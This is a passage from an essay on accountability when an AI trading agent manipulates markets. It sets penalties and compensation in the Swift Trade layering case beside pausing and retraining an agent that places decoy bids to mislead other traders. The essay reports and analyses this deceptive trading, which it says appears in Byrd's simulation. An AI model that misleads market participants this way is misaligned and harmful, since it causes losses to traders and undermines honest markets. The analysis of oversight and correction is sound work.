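| Punishing a person or company | Only indirectly | What people there intended, knew or recklessly ignored |
| Compensating other traders | No | Whether the orders caused losses, and how large they were |
| Pausing the agent | No | Whether it is likely to go on misleading people |
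| Retraining it or using it elsewhere | Yes | Whether it stops when misleading people no longer benefits it |

Human intent should still matter for punishment, because a deliberate scheme deserves a harsher penalty than an accident. The FSA estimated that Swift Trade had made a net profit of more than £1.75 million, and the tribunal upheld an £8 million penalty for what it called a "cynical" course of manipulation that the company had tried to conceal. A penalty that large would be hard to justify for the small firm, which was careless but had no plan to deceive anyone. Punishing the agent itself makes little sense. Developers may need to change it for safety, but they can do that without deciding whether it deserves blame.

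Compensation depends on what caused a loss and how large it was, which can be just as difficult to prove as intent. A partner at GSA Capital, an investment firm that complained about Swift Trade, estimated that the layering might have cost the firm as much as $30,000 a day. The tribunal believed he was sincere but had no clear evidence for a confident finding about the losses. In Byrd's simulation, most of the losses fell on traders who did not read the order book, and they would find it hard to discover who had caused their losses.

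A firm can pause an agent on much weaker evidence than a finding of intent requires. Goldman Sachs reported the Da Vinci traders to the FSA on December 21, 2010, and ended their access the next day, more than four years before the High Court ruled on what they had done. Waiting for that ruling would have let the trading continue. Pausing an AI agent is less serious than removing a person from a job, and the firm can restore the agent's access if the alarm was false.

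Deciding how to retrain the agent takes more information, because the developer has to know what to change. The relevant kind of intent is causal, so the developer can use the counterfactual test. If the agent stops placing large bids when other traders ignore them, the developer should change the rewards that made decoys worthwhile and check whether the agent uses similar tactics in negotiations or other work. If the agent keeps placing the bids, the developer should look for a fault, an ambiguous instruction, or a habit left over from training.
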